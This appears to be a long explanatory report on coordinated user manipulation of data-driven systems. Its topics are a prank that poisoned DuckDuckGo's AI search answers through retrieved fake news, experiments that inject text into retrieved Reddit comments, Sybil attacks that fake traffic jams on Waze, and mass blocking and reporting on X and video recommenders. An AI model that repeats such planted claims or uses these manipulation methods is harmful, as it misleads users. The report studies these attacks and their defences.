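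Accounts differ on how the story got in. Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed and regurgitated" it. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes it to "poisoned training or input data", which covers two very different explanations. Training would have changed the model's weights, while retrieval leaves them unchanged and gives the model text from web pages that the system looks up when a user asks a question.

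The evidence strongly suggests that the rabies answer came from retrieval. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a short answer from it and links to one or two sources. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the rabies answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

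Training is also an unlikely route, given the models involved. Dellinger reports that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. At least three of the models listed, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, came out before the forum existed. DuckDuckGo also couldn't retrain Anthropic's model, though it could correct its own search feature.

The forum's posts may not have reached Search Assist directly. Tom's Guide says the feature used Reddit as its source, but neither of the two links in the answer led to Reddit. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) reports that WKNA49, a fake news site apparently run largely by AI, had based its article on the forum's story. The search feature could then treat a joke as a news report.

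Local share matters in retrieval too. Futurism, which broke the story, published a screenshot of the answer under the query "when did trump die of rabies". Almost nobody except the pranksters and the sites that copied them had written about that, so a search would mostly find their pages. A general question about the president's health would have brought up thousands of ordinary news reports.

A false answer of this kind doesn't require 45,000 people. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Such a short delay suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page rather than trained on it, despite the post's title. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit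 to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Cornell experiment in which researchers added promotional text to copies of Reddit comments as an AI system retrieved them. Adding one sentence that praised a Mexican restaurant near Austin got the restaurant into the answer.

It is not known whether r/poisonai has changed any model's weights. Reddit is a major source of text for AI companies, so some of the forum's posts may well have entered training data. But companies filter what they collect, and a model trained on the whole forum could learn that the stories are jokes. Some chatbots had already told users that Vance was alive and that the rabies story was satire, and the forum's members complained about this in character.

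### Proving that users caused an error

The attack on reCAPTCHA failed because the service accepted a wrong answer only if three people it had picked at random agreed on it. Tay embarrassed Microsoft because one person could put words into its public posts without other users agreeing or the model learning anything. The other two cases are hard to attribute. Google Translate produced an error, but no campaign is known to have caused it. The r/poisonai campaign was followed by a false answer, but the two were linked only through a fake news site and a search system, and any effect on training remains hidden.

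Users caused a model's error if the model would not have made it without their data. The operator can test this by removing the suspect records, training again and checking whether the error disappears. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so the operator would need several runs with the records and several without. That is practical for a small résumé classifier, but few companies would retrain a large commercial model even twice to explain one error.

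Outsiders don't have the records or the weights. They can save the false answer, but it could have come from the campaign, from ordinary data or from a page the system had just retrieved. Turning off web search helps to rule out retrieval, but it doesn't distinguish the campaign's posts from other text that contains the same claim. A famous prank soon generates plenty of such text, since every news article about it, as with the rabies story, repeats the claim.

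Organisers who wanted to prove that their campaign had affected a model would have to plan the test in advance. They could invent ten meaningless claims, choose five at random to spread and keep the other five secret. When a new model came out, they could ask it about all ten with web search turned off. If it endorsed exactly the five they had spread, luck would be a poor explanation, because there are 252 ways to choose five claims from ten. The organisers would also have to stop journalists from repeating the claims before the test, which is difficult for a group that recruits in public.

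## Fake and real traffic jams on Waze and Google Maps

A campaign against a traffic map is much easier to test than one against a chatbot. The map averages live data instead of retraining a model, so a few slow phones can change it within minutes, and anyone with the app can see the result. Security researchers have used this to work out how many cars it takes to create a false jam on Waze, a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013.

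Waze estimates traffic speeds from the GPS positions that its users' phones send and directs drivers around congestion. Users can also report accidents, road closures and police cars by hand. Anyone who drives past and sees nothing can mark a report as "not there".

### Jams on empty roads

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, simulated cars on Waze by running the app in software that imitates a phone and feeding it false GPS positions along a road. Because a fake jam could have sent real drivers on pointless detours, they tested in the early hours of the morning on nearly deserted roads, in areas with plenty of other routes. They scanned continuously for other Waze users nearby and stopped if any came close, which happened in two tests. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

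One slow virtual car was enough to make Waze show a jam on a road with no other users. Waze coloured the road red when the speed fell below a threshold that depended on the type of road. The threshold was 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, 20 mph on a local road with a 45 mph limit, and 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. The first tests took place in Texas, and tests on 18 more roads in five other states and British Columbia gave the same results.

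Attackers on a busier road have to outweigh drivers who report normal speeds. To find out how Waze combined conflicting reports, the researchers sent a slow group and a fast group of virtual cars past the same point at the same time, varied the numbers and read the resulting speed off the map. It didn't match the average, but it did match this formula:

V = (N₁ · V₁ + N₂ · A) / (N₁ + N₂)

N₁ is the number of cars in the larger group and V₁ is their speed. N₂ is the number in the smaller group, and A is the plain average speed of all the cars. In effect, Waze replaced the speed of each car in the smaller group with A.

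Suppose five cars pass a point on a highway, some at 10 mph and the others at 65. With two slow cars, the plain average is 43 mph and the formula gives

(3 · 65 + 2 · 43) / 5 = 56.2 mph

so the road stays clear. If one of the fast cars slows to 10 mph, the average falls to 32 and the formula gives

(3 · 10 + 2 · 32) / 5 = 18.8 mph

which is a jam. One car changing sides takes 37 mph off the speed on the map, whereas it takes only 11 mph off the plain average.

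The plain average also falls below the 40 mph threshold in this example, so the formula didn't make the jam any easier to create. With more cars, it makes the attack slightly harder. If 100 cars pass at the same two speeds, the plain average drops below 40 mph once 46 of them are slow. The formula still gives 52 mph with 49 slow cars, but with 51 it gives 23 mph, which is close to the slow cars' own speed. A minority can't create a jam on this road even by stopping dead, which is reasonable because a few cyclists or broken-down cars shouldn't make the map show a jam.

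The researchers inferred the formula from outside, and Waze may have changed it since. They could check only part of it at full highway speed, because the map showed a speed only when there was a jam. They therefore confirmed results like the 18.8 mph figure, but the 56.2 mph figure depends on the formula also holding for clear roads.

They then tested whether a majority could keep a jam going. Three virtual cars drove slowly past a spot and looped back every 10 minutes, while two others, simulating honest drivers, passed at high speed equally often. The jam stayed on the map for all 50 minutes of the test. Otherwise, a jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by, and disappeared 2 to 5 minutes after the combined speed returned to normal.

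A red road doesn't always divert traffic, since Waze changes a driver's route only when the detour is faster than waiting. Diversions help the attackers because they send away the drivers whose normal speed would have cleared the fake jam. False accident reports reached Google Maps about two minutes after they appeared on Waze, but the fake jams didn't spread there. A false report lasted about half an hour unless two users in a row marked it "not there", and the attackers could prolong it by having their other virtual cars "thank" the car that filed it.

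### A thousand cars on one computer

Imitating a whole phone takes a lot of computing power, so the team's laptop could run only 10 imitation phones at once. They therefore intercepted the messages between their own phone and Waze's server, worked out the format and wrote a short program that sent the same messages without a phone. One ordinary server ran 1,000 of these virtual cars with 2% of its processor and 11% of its memory. Another program could register 1,000 accounts for them in a day.

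On a secluded highway in Texas, the researchers had all 1,000 simulated cars travel at 15 mph for an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it until the test ended. It accepted all 1,000 simultaneous drivers from one internet address. But a single car could have created the same jam on an empty road, so the test doesn't show how the fleet would have fared in heavy traffic.

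### Why free accounts defeat any vote

Suppose 500 real phones report a clear road and an attacker adds 500 virtual ones that report a jam. The server would receive the same data if the road were jammed, with the real phones reporting the jam and the attacker's phones reporting a clear road. Any rule that uses only the reported speeds must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Replacing the average with a median or with Waze's formula doesn't help. Requiring more votes, as reCAPTCHA did, only increases the number of accounts the attacker needs, which is no obstacle if they are free.

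An operator therefore has to know something about who is behind the accounts. In *The Sybil Attack*, the paper that gave the attack its name, Douceur (2002) studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with each other directly. Without a trusted authority to vouch for members, the only direct way to show that two accounts belong to different parties is to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

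The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest device, though, so an attacker with 1,000 times that device's computing power can pass as 1,000 devices. The system also has to test all accounts at once, because if it tests them as they join, the attacker can use the same machine to get any number of accounts through, one after another. If the system instead admits anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

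Waze has a central operator that could act as the authority, but it would still need a way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for this, and that in practice it requires manual or in-person checks, which are expensive on a large scale. The defences that follow are meant to achieve a similar result at lower cost.

### Phones that have met

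Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether phones had been physically close to each other, because a virtual car can be given any location but can't pick up a radio signal from the car in front.

The server would choose two phones that report being within about 80 metres of each other. It would have one turn on its Wi-Fi hotspot under a new random name chosen by the server, and have the other report which name it detects. In a test between two cars on a highway, averaging 65 mph, the second phone detected the name 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

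Each successful check would create a link between the two accounts, and repeated meetings would strengthen it. Over weeks or months, these links would form a network that the researchers call a proximity graph. Attackers could freely link their virtual cars to each other by passing the random name from one to the next. To link them to real drivers, they would have to take a real phone on the road and use it as a gateway.

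The server would then look for groups of accounts with few links to everyone else. It would start from a few places it trusts, such as hotels with public Wi-Fi at a known address, and calculate where short random walks along the links would end up. Each walk is more likely to follow a strong link than a weak one. If a real driver has 100 equally strong links and one leads to the attacker's phone, a walk that reaches this driver has a 1% chance of moving to that phone next. An account's score is the chance that a walk ends there, divided by the total strength of its links, and the accounts with the lowest scores are the suspects. The method, SybilRank, was already in use on a social network with tens of millions of members.

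The researchers had no suitable records of real drivers' meetings, so they simulated 10,000 real users, 1,000 virtual cars and 10 trusted places. They measured how often a randomly chosen virtual car scored lower than a randomly chosen real user, where 50% would be no better than guessing. When all the virtual cars depended on one real phone, the figure was above 98%, even if that phone had made 50,000 links with real users. An attacker needed at least 500 real phones to bring it down to 50%. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested a different detection algorithm on the same kind of network. It scored above 90% against one real phone and above 80% against 100, so the method doesn't depend heavily on the choice of algorithm.

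Small fleets were harder to detect. With one real phone behind them, the figure was 99% for 100 virtual cars, 95% for 50 and 90% for 20. This is a weakness on quiet roads, where three or four cars may be enough to fake a jam.

Even an excellent ranking can produce false alarms, depending on where the operator sets the cutoff. In one test, the researchers treated the bottom 10% of accounts as fake, or 1,100 of 11,000. Only 1,000 accounts were fake, so at least 100 real users were wrongly included, or 1% of all real users. At the same rate, an app with 50 million users would wrongly flag half a million. *Ghost Riders* suggests giving suspects less weight in the traffic average instead of banning them, and lifting the restriction once a new driver has made a trip and met some other users. It suggests similar treatment for people who deny the app access to Wi-Fi.

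The scheme would use a little of honest users' battery power and take away some of their privacy, since the operator would hold a record of which users had been near each other. The researchers recommended it to Waze and were still working with the company in 2018, but they didn't report that Waze had adopted it.

### What a fake account costs

Checking phone numbers is much simpler. Waze introduced a check by text message while working with Wang and colleagues, who got past it with a service that rents out temporary numbers.

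A public index now tracks what such services charge each day to pass a text-message check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the average price in the year to July 2025 as $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the British price, 1,000 working accounts would cost about $100 if every verification succeeded, and about $500 if four in five failed and the buyer had to pay for them all.

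Numbers from physical SIM cards work better than virtual ones because platforms struggle to tell them apart from ordinary customers' numbers. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for this purpose. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Honest customers face the same costs and rules, and people without a phone number or the right documents may lose access altogether.

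An operator could charge for accounts directly, for instance by requiring a payment card or a small subscription. At $1 per account, 1,000 virtual cars would cost $1,000, which might deter a prankster but not a business with money at stake. The fee would also drive away some honest drivers, whose data the map needs to outweigh the fake reports. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists paid subscriptions and card checks among measures that often fail against capable AI, exclude people or intrude on their privacy.

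*Device attestation* makes the attacker buy hardware. A security chip in the phone signs a statement that the genuine app is running on a genuine device, and the server ignores any phone that can't supply that statement. Apple and Google each offer app developers a version. It would have stopped the program that simulated 1,000 cars on one server, but it can also lock out people with old phones or unofficial operating systems. A weaker method is to hide a secret key in the app and require it with every message, but a determined attacker can extract the key. The messaging app Yik Yak adopted this method after the Waze study.

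A genuine phone can still report a false position. Wang and colleagues considered tamper-proof location hardware but rejected it because it would be expensive for each user and would work only if every device had it.

### Influence that users have to earn

An operator can look at how useful an account's contributions have been instead of asking who is behind it. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) developed this idea for services that predict how much someone will like a film or a book.

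Suppose a service predicts that Anna will give a film three stars. Another user then rates it highly, which raises the prediction for Anna to three and a half. If Anna gives the film four stars, the other user's rating has halved the error, and that user earns some credit. If she gives it two, the rating has made the error worse, and the user loses credit.

The service limits each user's influence on the next prediction so that they can do no more damage than the credit they have earned plus a starting allowance of c/n. The number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand is n, and c is the total damage it will accept from all of them. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.001 of damage before it has helped anyone. However the 1,000 accounts behave, their total damage can't exceed the good they have done by more than 1.

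The drawback is that the service also largely ignores honest newcomers' ratings until they have built up some credit. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it loses from each honest user grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. If c stays at 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the limit on this loss. They also prove that any method with the same guarantee must lose about this much in the worst case, since it takes many ratings to distinguish a well-informed newcomer from someone guessing at random. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the service has to discard everything honest users tell it. Earned influence therefore can't replace a price on accounts, although it can make a modest price much more effective.

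The method would be harder to apply to a traffic map because a driver who takes the detour never finds out whether the jam was real, whereas Anna checks every prediction by watching the film and rating it herself. The guarantee covers total damage but not damage to any single item, so an attacker could earn credit by reporting accurately across the city for a year, then use it against one street. Waze ranks users by their contributions and the thanks they receive, but an attacker's other accounts can supply the thanks.

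### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose a more direct solution, a *personhood credential*, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The issuer, which could be a government or a private organisation, gives each eligible person at most one. A state could offer one to everybody with a tax number.

The holder keeps the credential on a phone. When the holder opens an account, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the service that the holder has a valid credential without revealing the credential. The service also receives a pseudonym unique to that person and that service. If the same person tries to register again, the pseudonym is the same, so the service can refuse. Other services receive different pseudonyms for that person, and the services can't link these pseudonyms even with the issuer's help.

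With a single issuer, an attacker would need the credentials of 1,000 people to run 1,000 virtual cars. The attacker could still steal them or rent them from their holders, as suppliers already do with phone numbers. If there were several issuers, one person might hold several credentials, but the total would still be limited. The scheme also depends on the strength of its cryptography and on the issuer's ability to tell real applicants from impostors.

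Adler and colleagues warn that honest users could face unequal access and limits on free expression, and that issuers and large services could gain too much power. Someone without a tax number might be unable to report a pothole. In a map app, all of a driver's trips would carry the same pseudonym, so a regular journey between two addresses could reveal who the driver was. In 2024, the researchers were still calling for pilot projects, and cited a credential in British Columbia and the European Union's digital wallets as related work.

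### Ninety-nine real phones

In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart full of phones moving slowly along empty streets, which turned red on Google Maps. eWeek's *Google Maps Now Shows Live Traffic Reports for Back Roads* quotes a Google product manager explaining that the map, like Waze, continuously combines the speeds of the phones on the road.

Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that the cart held 99 phones, each with its own SIM card and running navigation. The jam disappeared if the cart stopped or if a single car drove past at normal speed. My Modern Met's *Artist Creates Virtual Traffic Jam on Google Maps* reports that Weckert needed almost a year to prepare because he had to collect cheap phones and persuade friends to lend him theirs.

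Android Authority initially wondered whether the video was a hoax, but a Google Maps engineer wrote on Twitter that he believed the trick was possible. Google didn't dispute it and replied, "Whether via car or cart or camel, we love seeing creative uses". WRAL's *An Artist Pulled 99 Phones Around In A Wagon* reports that Google told Business Insider it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

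Under the formula that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, one fast car passing 99 slow phones would have made almost no difference, so Google Maps must have combined the reports in another way. It may have treated phones that travelled together as one vehicle, as it would need to do with the passengers on a bus. Or it may have given more weight to fast vehicles, since a car can't drive at normal speed through a real jam. Google hasn't explained which it did. Either rule would be a better defence than counting phones, and neither requires users to prove their identity.

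Weckert carried out a Sybil attack, since one person operated many devices, but most of the defences above would not have stopped him. His phones had real SIM cards and could have run the genuine app on genuine hardware. They could have passed the Wi-Fi test with any driver who came near, because they were physically there. A personhood credential would have exposed him if he had registered every phone himself, but not if 99 friends had each registered one and lent it to him.

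### Residents against Waze

Some people have tried to fool Waze with false reports rather than fake devices. When roadworks closed a route through Takoma Park, Maryland, traffic on Timothy Connor's quiet street rose by several hundred cars an hour, partly because Waze was sending drivers along it. *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze at war* (Hendrix, 2016) describes how Connor copied a tactic from Southern California and reported accidents, speed traps and other obstructions that didn't exist. He did this every rush hour, according to *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* (Brasuell, 2016).

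His reports had little effect, and within two weeks they no longer appeared on the map. "They were on to me," he said in the NZ Herald's version of Hendrix's report. In California, neighbours had organised campaigns in which several people reported the same obstruction to make it more credible. Waze's head of communications, Julie Mossler, said this couldn't work for long, because the next 10 drivers would report that nothing was there. Waze could also tell when a user wasn't moving, and it suspended people it suspected of tampering with the map.

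Mossler had an interest in making the map sound secure, but the experiments broadly support her. Two "not there" reports in a row were enough to remove a false accident. The neighbours could have kept it up by thanking each other for the report, as the virtual cars did, but on a busy street a constant stream of honest drivers could have marked it "not there".

These residents were real people, so identity checks would not have stopped them. They failed because other drivers outnumbered them on their own streets. Connor once counted a car every two seconds, or 30 a minute. If one driver in ten was using Waze, the app received about three honest speed reports a minute, or 15 every five minutes. A neighbour who drove round the block every five minutes would add one report in that time, so at least 16 neighbours would have to drive slowly with the app on to outnumber the honest reports.

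Such a protest would hardly be an attack on the map, however, because the jam would be real. Parked cars left only a single lane on Connor's street, so anyone who drove along it at 10 mph would hold up the drivers behind, and Waze would show the jam accurately. Officials in Portland, Oregon, achieved something similar without a protest. When drivers avoiding roadworks crowded onto a street meant for bicycles, the officials put barrels on parts of it to keep out through traffic, and the navigation apps soon adjusted.

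## Mass blocking on Twitter

People who have no objection to an account on a social network usually scroll on without pressing anything, so they don't counteract other users' blocks and reports the way honest drivers clear a false traffic jam by driving past it. In spring 2023, this led to an official security warning about Twitter, now called X.

### A security flaw made of ordinary clicks

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. Three days later, MITRE (2023), the non-profit that runs the CVE list of known software flaws, published CVE-2023-29218, an entry about this code. The entry describes attackers who get many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report the same target, which lowers the target's "reputation score". It was the first CVE for the published code, according to a tweet reproduced in *CVE-2023-29218* (jpluimers, 2023).

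Analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database judged the attack easy to carry out over the internet, with no special access needed. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) lists its severity as 7.5, or "high". The analysts classed the damage as a loss of availability, the category for an attack that knocks a server offline, and recorded no damage to the integrity of data. This classification is an odd fit because the target's posts stay online, and if a model learns from the blocks to rank those posts lower, the attack is closer to data poisoning.

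Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained the ranking in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each tweet a user might see, models predicted how likely that user was to like it, reply to it and so on. Twitter multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

score = w₁ · p₁ + w₂ · p₂ + …

Some of the weights were negative. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social-media tools, quotes them from Twitter's April 2023 documentation. The probability that the user would block or mute the author, or ask to see less of them, had a weight of −74, and the probability of a report had a weight of −369.

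The formula doesn't count blocks, but a group's blocks could still affect it because the models learned to make predictions from users' past reactions to tweets. If several hundred people blocked an author, the models might predict that others would too. Blocks might also act more directly, through the reputation score mentioned in the CVE entry. That score is attached to the account itself and could reduce its reach among all users at once.

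MITRE also wrote in the entry that attackers had exploited the flaw "in the wild" in March and April 2023, but it named no victim and gave no number of accounts or measurement of lost reach. It cited a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, the code, a blog post and three tweets, one of them from Twitter's owner, Elon Musk. The code had been public for only three days when MITRE published the entry, which left little time to measure any effects. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment to the record and entered "none" under exploitation.

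Outsiders could not have settled the question by running the code, because Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy. Without these, they could not calculate a real tweet's score with and without the blocks. Even if they had known how far the score dropped, they could not have worked out how much reach the tweet lost. Narayanan makes this point about paying subscribers, whose scores Twitter multiplied by a factor of two to four. Their reach could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how users reacted.

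Twitter replied that letting negative reactions affect the ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". MITRE added the reply in June 2023 and marked the entry as disputed. There is a good case for the design, and Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their own feeds. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about coordination. A company can reasonably count blocks and still doubt that 1,000 blocks organised in a group chat are independent opinions.

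Users continued to suspect such attacks. *Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2025) describes bots that replied to posts within moments and then blocked the person who had posted. The economic historian Phil Magness, who had seen the same thing, thought the bots were meant to make it look as if many people were blocking the account. The article's writer did lose reach, but admits that it is hard to know whether the bots were the cause.

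### How X now counts blocks and reports

X published new versions of its code in 2026. The January version predicted blocks, mutes, reports and clicks on "not interested" separately and gave each a negative weight, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called an early 2026 release a "redacted" version of the real system. A release in August added much of what was missing, including the working weights and the code that trains the ranking model.

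| Predicted reaction | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on the release, explains that X added a comment to the code to correct the many people who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights still multiply predicted probabilities, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

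Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance that a user will like a post and a 0.002% chance that they will report it. The predicted like adds 0.01 to the post's score, and the predicted report subtracts about 0.005. If a campaign raised the predicted chance of a report to 0.02%, the report would subtract 0.047, nearly five times what the like adds. When the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow range just above zero, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code. The post then ranks below every post whose total isn't negative.

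A small group might be enough for that. At a rate of 0.002%, a post that 100,000 people see would get two reports, and 18 more would raise the rate tenfold. X's model also uses each viewer's history and reactions to other posts, so it wouldn't just adopt the new rate. But reports are rare, and the résumé theory showed why a group needs few members when its signal is rare. X gives reports a large weight so that they matter despite being rare, and this also makes a successful campaign more damaging.

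X's comment describes two limits on such campaigns. First, a negative reaction affects the ranking only if the post appeared in that user's home feed, so a group that opens a link from a chat and reports the post together should have little effect. Second, the reaction mainly changes what X recommends to people who behave similarly. If a politician's critics all report a post, they would mostly hide it from other critics, who were unlikely to enjoy it anyway.

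A determined group might get around the home-feed rule by following the target first, since the feed draws on accounts that users follow. Its members would then have to wait until X showed them the target's posts. They would also look more like the target's real followers, which might help them reach the people they wanted to influence. X released only artificial data with the code, so outsiders can't test how well either limit works against a real campaign.

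Social Media Today states that the penalties apply only to the individual viewer, which goes further than X's comment. This is true of the formula, but the predictions in it come from a model that learns from other people. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* includes the caveat that coordinated reports could still affect training, moderation or safety systems outside the formula.

The weights keep changing. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December 2026, while the weights for blocks, mutes and reports were the same as in August. The weight for a like had risen to 0.708, so "not interested" had become slightly weaker relative to a like, falling from 86 to 79 times its weight.

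### Turning a safety guarantee against other viewers

Unlike X, some recommenders designed by researchers guarantee a limit on how much unwanted material users will see. A coordinated group can exploit that guarantee.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. The app often ignored complaints, and it showed about 8% of the users studied a video again after they had reported it. The system adds a filter to an existing recommender. The filter removes videos whose predicted relevance to the viewer is below a threshold, and can replace them with videos the viewer has already watched without complaint.

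The operator chooses a limit L for the average fraction of recommendations that users will flag as unwanted. It then takes records from n users and raises the threshold until

(n · R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ L

R is the average fraction of their recommendations that these users flagged, counting only videos that pass the filter. The added 1 covers the case where the next user flags everything. If new users resemble those in the records, the limit holds on average, however poor the underlying recommender is.

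Suppose the limit is 2%, the operator has records from 10,000 users, and 100 of them agree to flag every video. Those 100 contribute one percentage point to R. To stay within the limit, the operator has to raise the threshold until everyone else flags only about 1% of their recommendations, half the promised limit. The stricter filter also removes many videos that these other users would have liked. A group of 200 would use up the whole 2%, and no threshold could meet the limit while its members still had videos to flag.

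Ordinary users do little to offset this because they rarely flag anything. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues studied the roughly 29% of sampled Kuaishou users who had given negative feedback at least once in a month. Even among them, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. If 99 people each flag one video in 1,000, one person flags every video, and all 100 watch the same number, that one person supplies 91% of the flags.

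*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) tested coordinated attacks on recommenders that learn from their users, using data from a large video-sharing platform. A group of 1% of users reduced the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, which gives a recommender more credit the nearer it puts relevant items to the top of the list. The groups used several simple strategies and needed little or no knowledge of the algorithm. The 20% drop was the worst result, so a typical attack may do less damage.

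The groups couldn't use reports alone to selectively suppress what some users saw. A threshold shared by all users would explain this, because raising it makes the filter stricter for the attackers' friends as well as their enemies. Such an attack is much less useful for silencing an opponent than for sabotaging a service.

As a defence, the researchers propose giving the guarantee to each user separately instead of to users as a whole, which they found can reduce the damage. If people's flags determine only their own filter, someone who flags everything mostly spoils their own feed. But getting enough data about each person is difficult. An operator applying the formula above to one user's past recommendation lists would need at least 99 lists without a flag before it could promise a limit of 1%. Kuaishou's heavier users would soon provide that many, since half of those in the 2025 dataset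 watched more than 4,600 videos in a month. For a newcomer, the service would have to use other people's data, which would give a coordinated group back some of its influence.

### Mass reporting by state employees

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the best-documented state campaign, in which abusive reporting of dissidents' social media accounts was one of dozens of tactics. The company banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used the chatbot to edit status reports on what the operators called "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The campaign involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms.

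Most of this evidence comes from the operators' own reports, and officials have a reason to exaggerate their work when reporting to superiors. OpenAI also searched public sources and found online activity that matched some of the tactics. This makes it likely that the operation existed, but doesn't establish how many dissidents lost reach or accounts because of false reports.

As with traffic maps, checks on fake accounts would hinder such a campaign but would not stop the employees from filing reports under their own names. Besides lowering a post's ranking, a report can lead the platform to suspend the target's account if a moderator accepts that the target broke the rules. Changes to the ranking formula would not prevent that.

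### When is a coordinated group an attacker?

Security researchers generally classify such campaigns by their effect on the system and the intentions of the people behind them. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) summarises work on "shilling" attacks, in which malicious users submit ratings to push some items up or "nuke" others. This approach is practical for engineers, who have to protect the rankings no matter who is distorting them. But it assumes malice, and the server logs record only the ratings, not the users' intentions.

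Other researchers, including Nicholas Vincent and colleagues in 2021, start from the imbalance of power between technology firms and their users, and describe users' data as leverage. Users can withhold their data, take it to a competitor or deliberately supply harmful data. On this view, coordination is comparable to a strike, because the data of 100,000 people might make a difference to a firm when one person's does not.

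Coordination can even improve a service. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies what happens when a recommender serves people with minority tastes badly and other users deliberately interact with the items those people like. When a very large group did this in a simulation, recommendations for people with minority tastes improved significantly, while the model's overall accuracy barely changed. A service that only wants to make good recommendations benefits too. Fans who promote a song, the subject of *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), are a harder case because other musicians are competing for the same places in the recommendations.

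Three tests could help separate legitimate campaigns from attacks: whether each account belongs to a different real person, whether the group feeds the system false signals, and whether the campaign harms anyone outside the group.

| Campaign | Real people? | False signals? | Who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State employees reporting dissidents | Partly | Yes | Dissidents and their readers |
| Viewers flagging every video | Yes | Yes | Other viewers |
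| Critics blocking an author they had never come across | Yes | Arguably | The author and willing readers |
| Harassment victims sharing a block list | Yes | No | The harassers, and any willing readers |
| Users boosting a niche item | Yes | Often | Hardly anyone |

Checking whether the accounts are real is the easiest test for a company to apply. It would catch many of the state's accounts, but not the viewers who sabotage a recommender or the critics who block a stranger.

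The test for false signals has the opposite problem, because it also classes the helpful users in the last row as attackers when they click on things they don't especially like. It is also hard to apply to a block. People normally block an account because they don't want to see it. The critics in the table may sincerely want that too, even if their main aim is to stop others from seeing it, and no company can tell the difference from a click.

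Harm to outsiders matters more, but it can't settle the question alone, since every honest bad review harms somebody. It also matters whom the campaign puts under pressure. The case for data leverage is strongest when users bargain with the firm that profits from their data. Mass blocking does that firm very little harm. The blocked author loses an audience, and readers who never joined the campaign lose posts they wanted to see. A group that blocks an author to reduce the author's reach is therefore hard to defend as leverage, even if every member is a real person with a sincere opinion.

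The CVE entry has too little information to apply these tests to the events of 2023. It doesn't identify the accounts or their targets, so the blocks could have come from bots, political opponents or people tired of being harassed. The last possibility is the most awkward for Twitter's critics, because the server receives the same data when 5,000 people adopt a shared block list to escape abuse as when 5,000 people try to silence somebody.

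A company can avoid judging blockers' motives if a block has its full effect on the blocker's own feed and very little on anyone else's. This gives harassment victims what they need without helping people who want to silence an author. X's rule about similar users and the proposal to give each viewer a separate guarantee are both steps in this direction.

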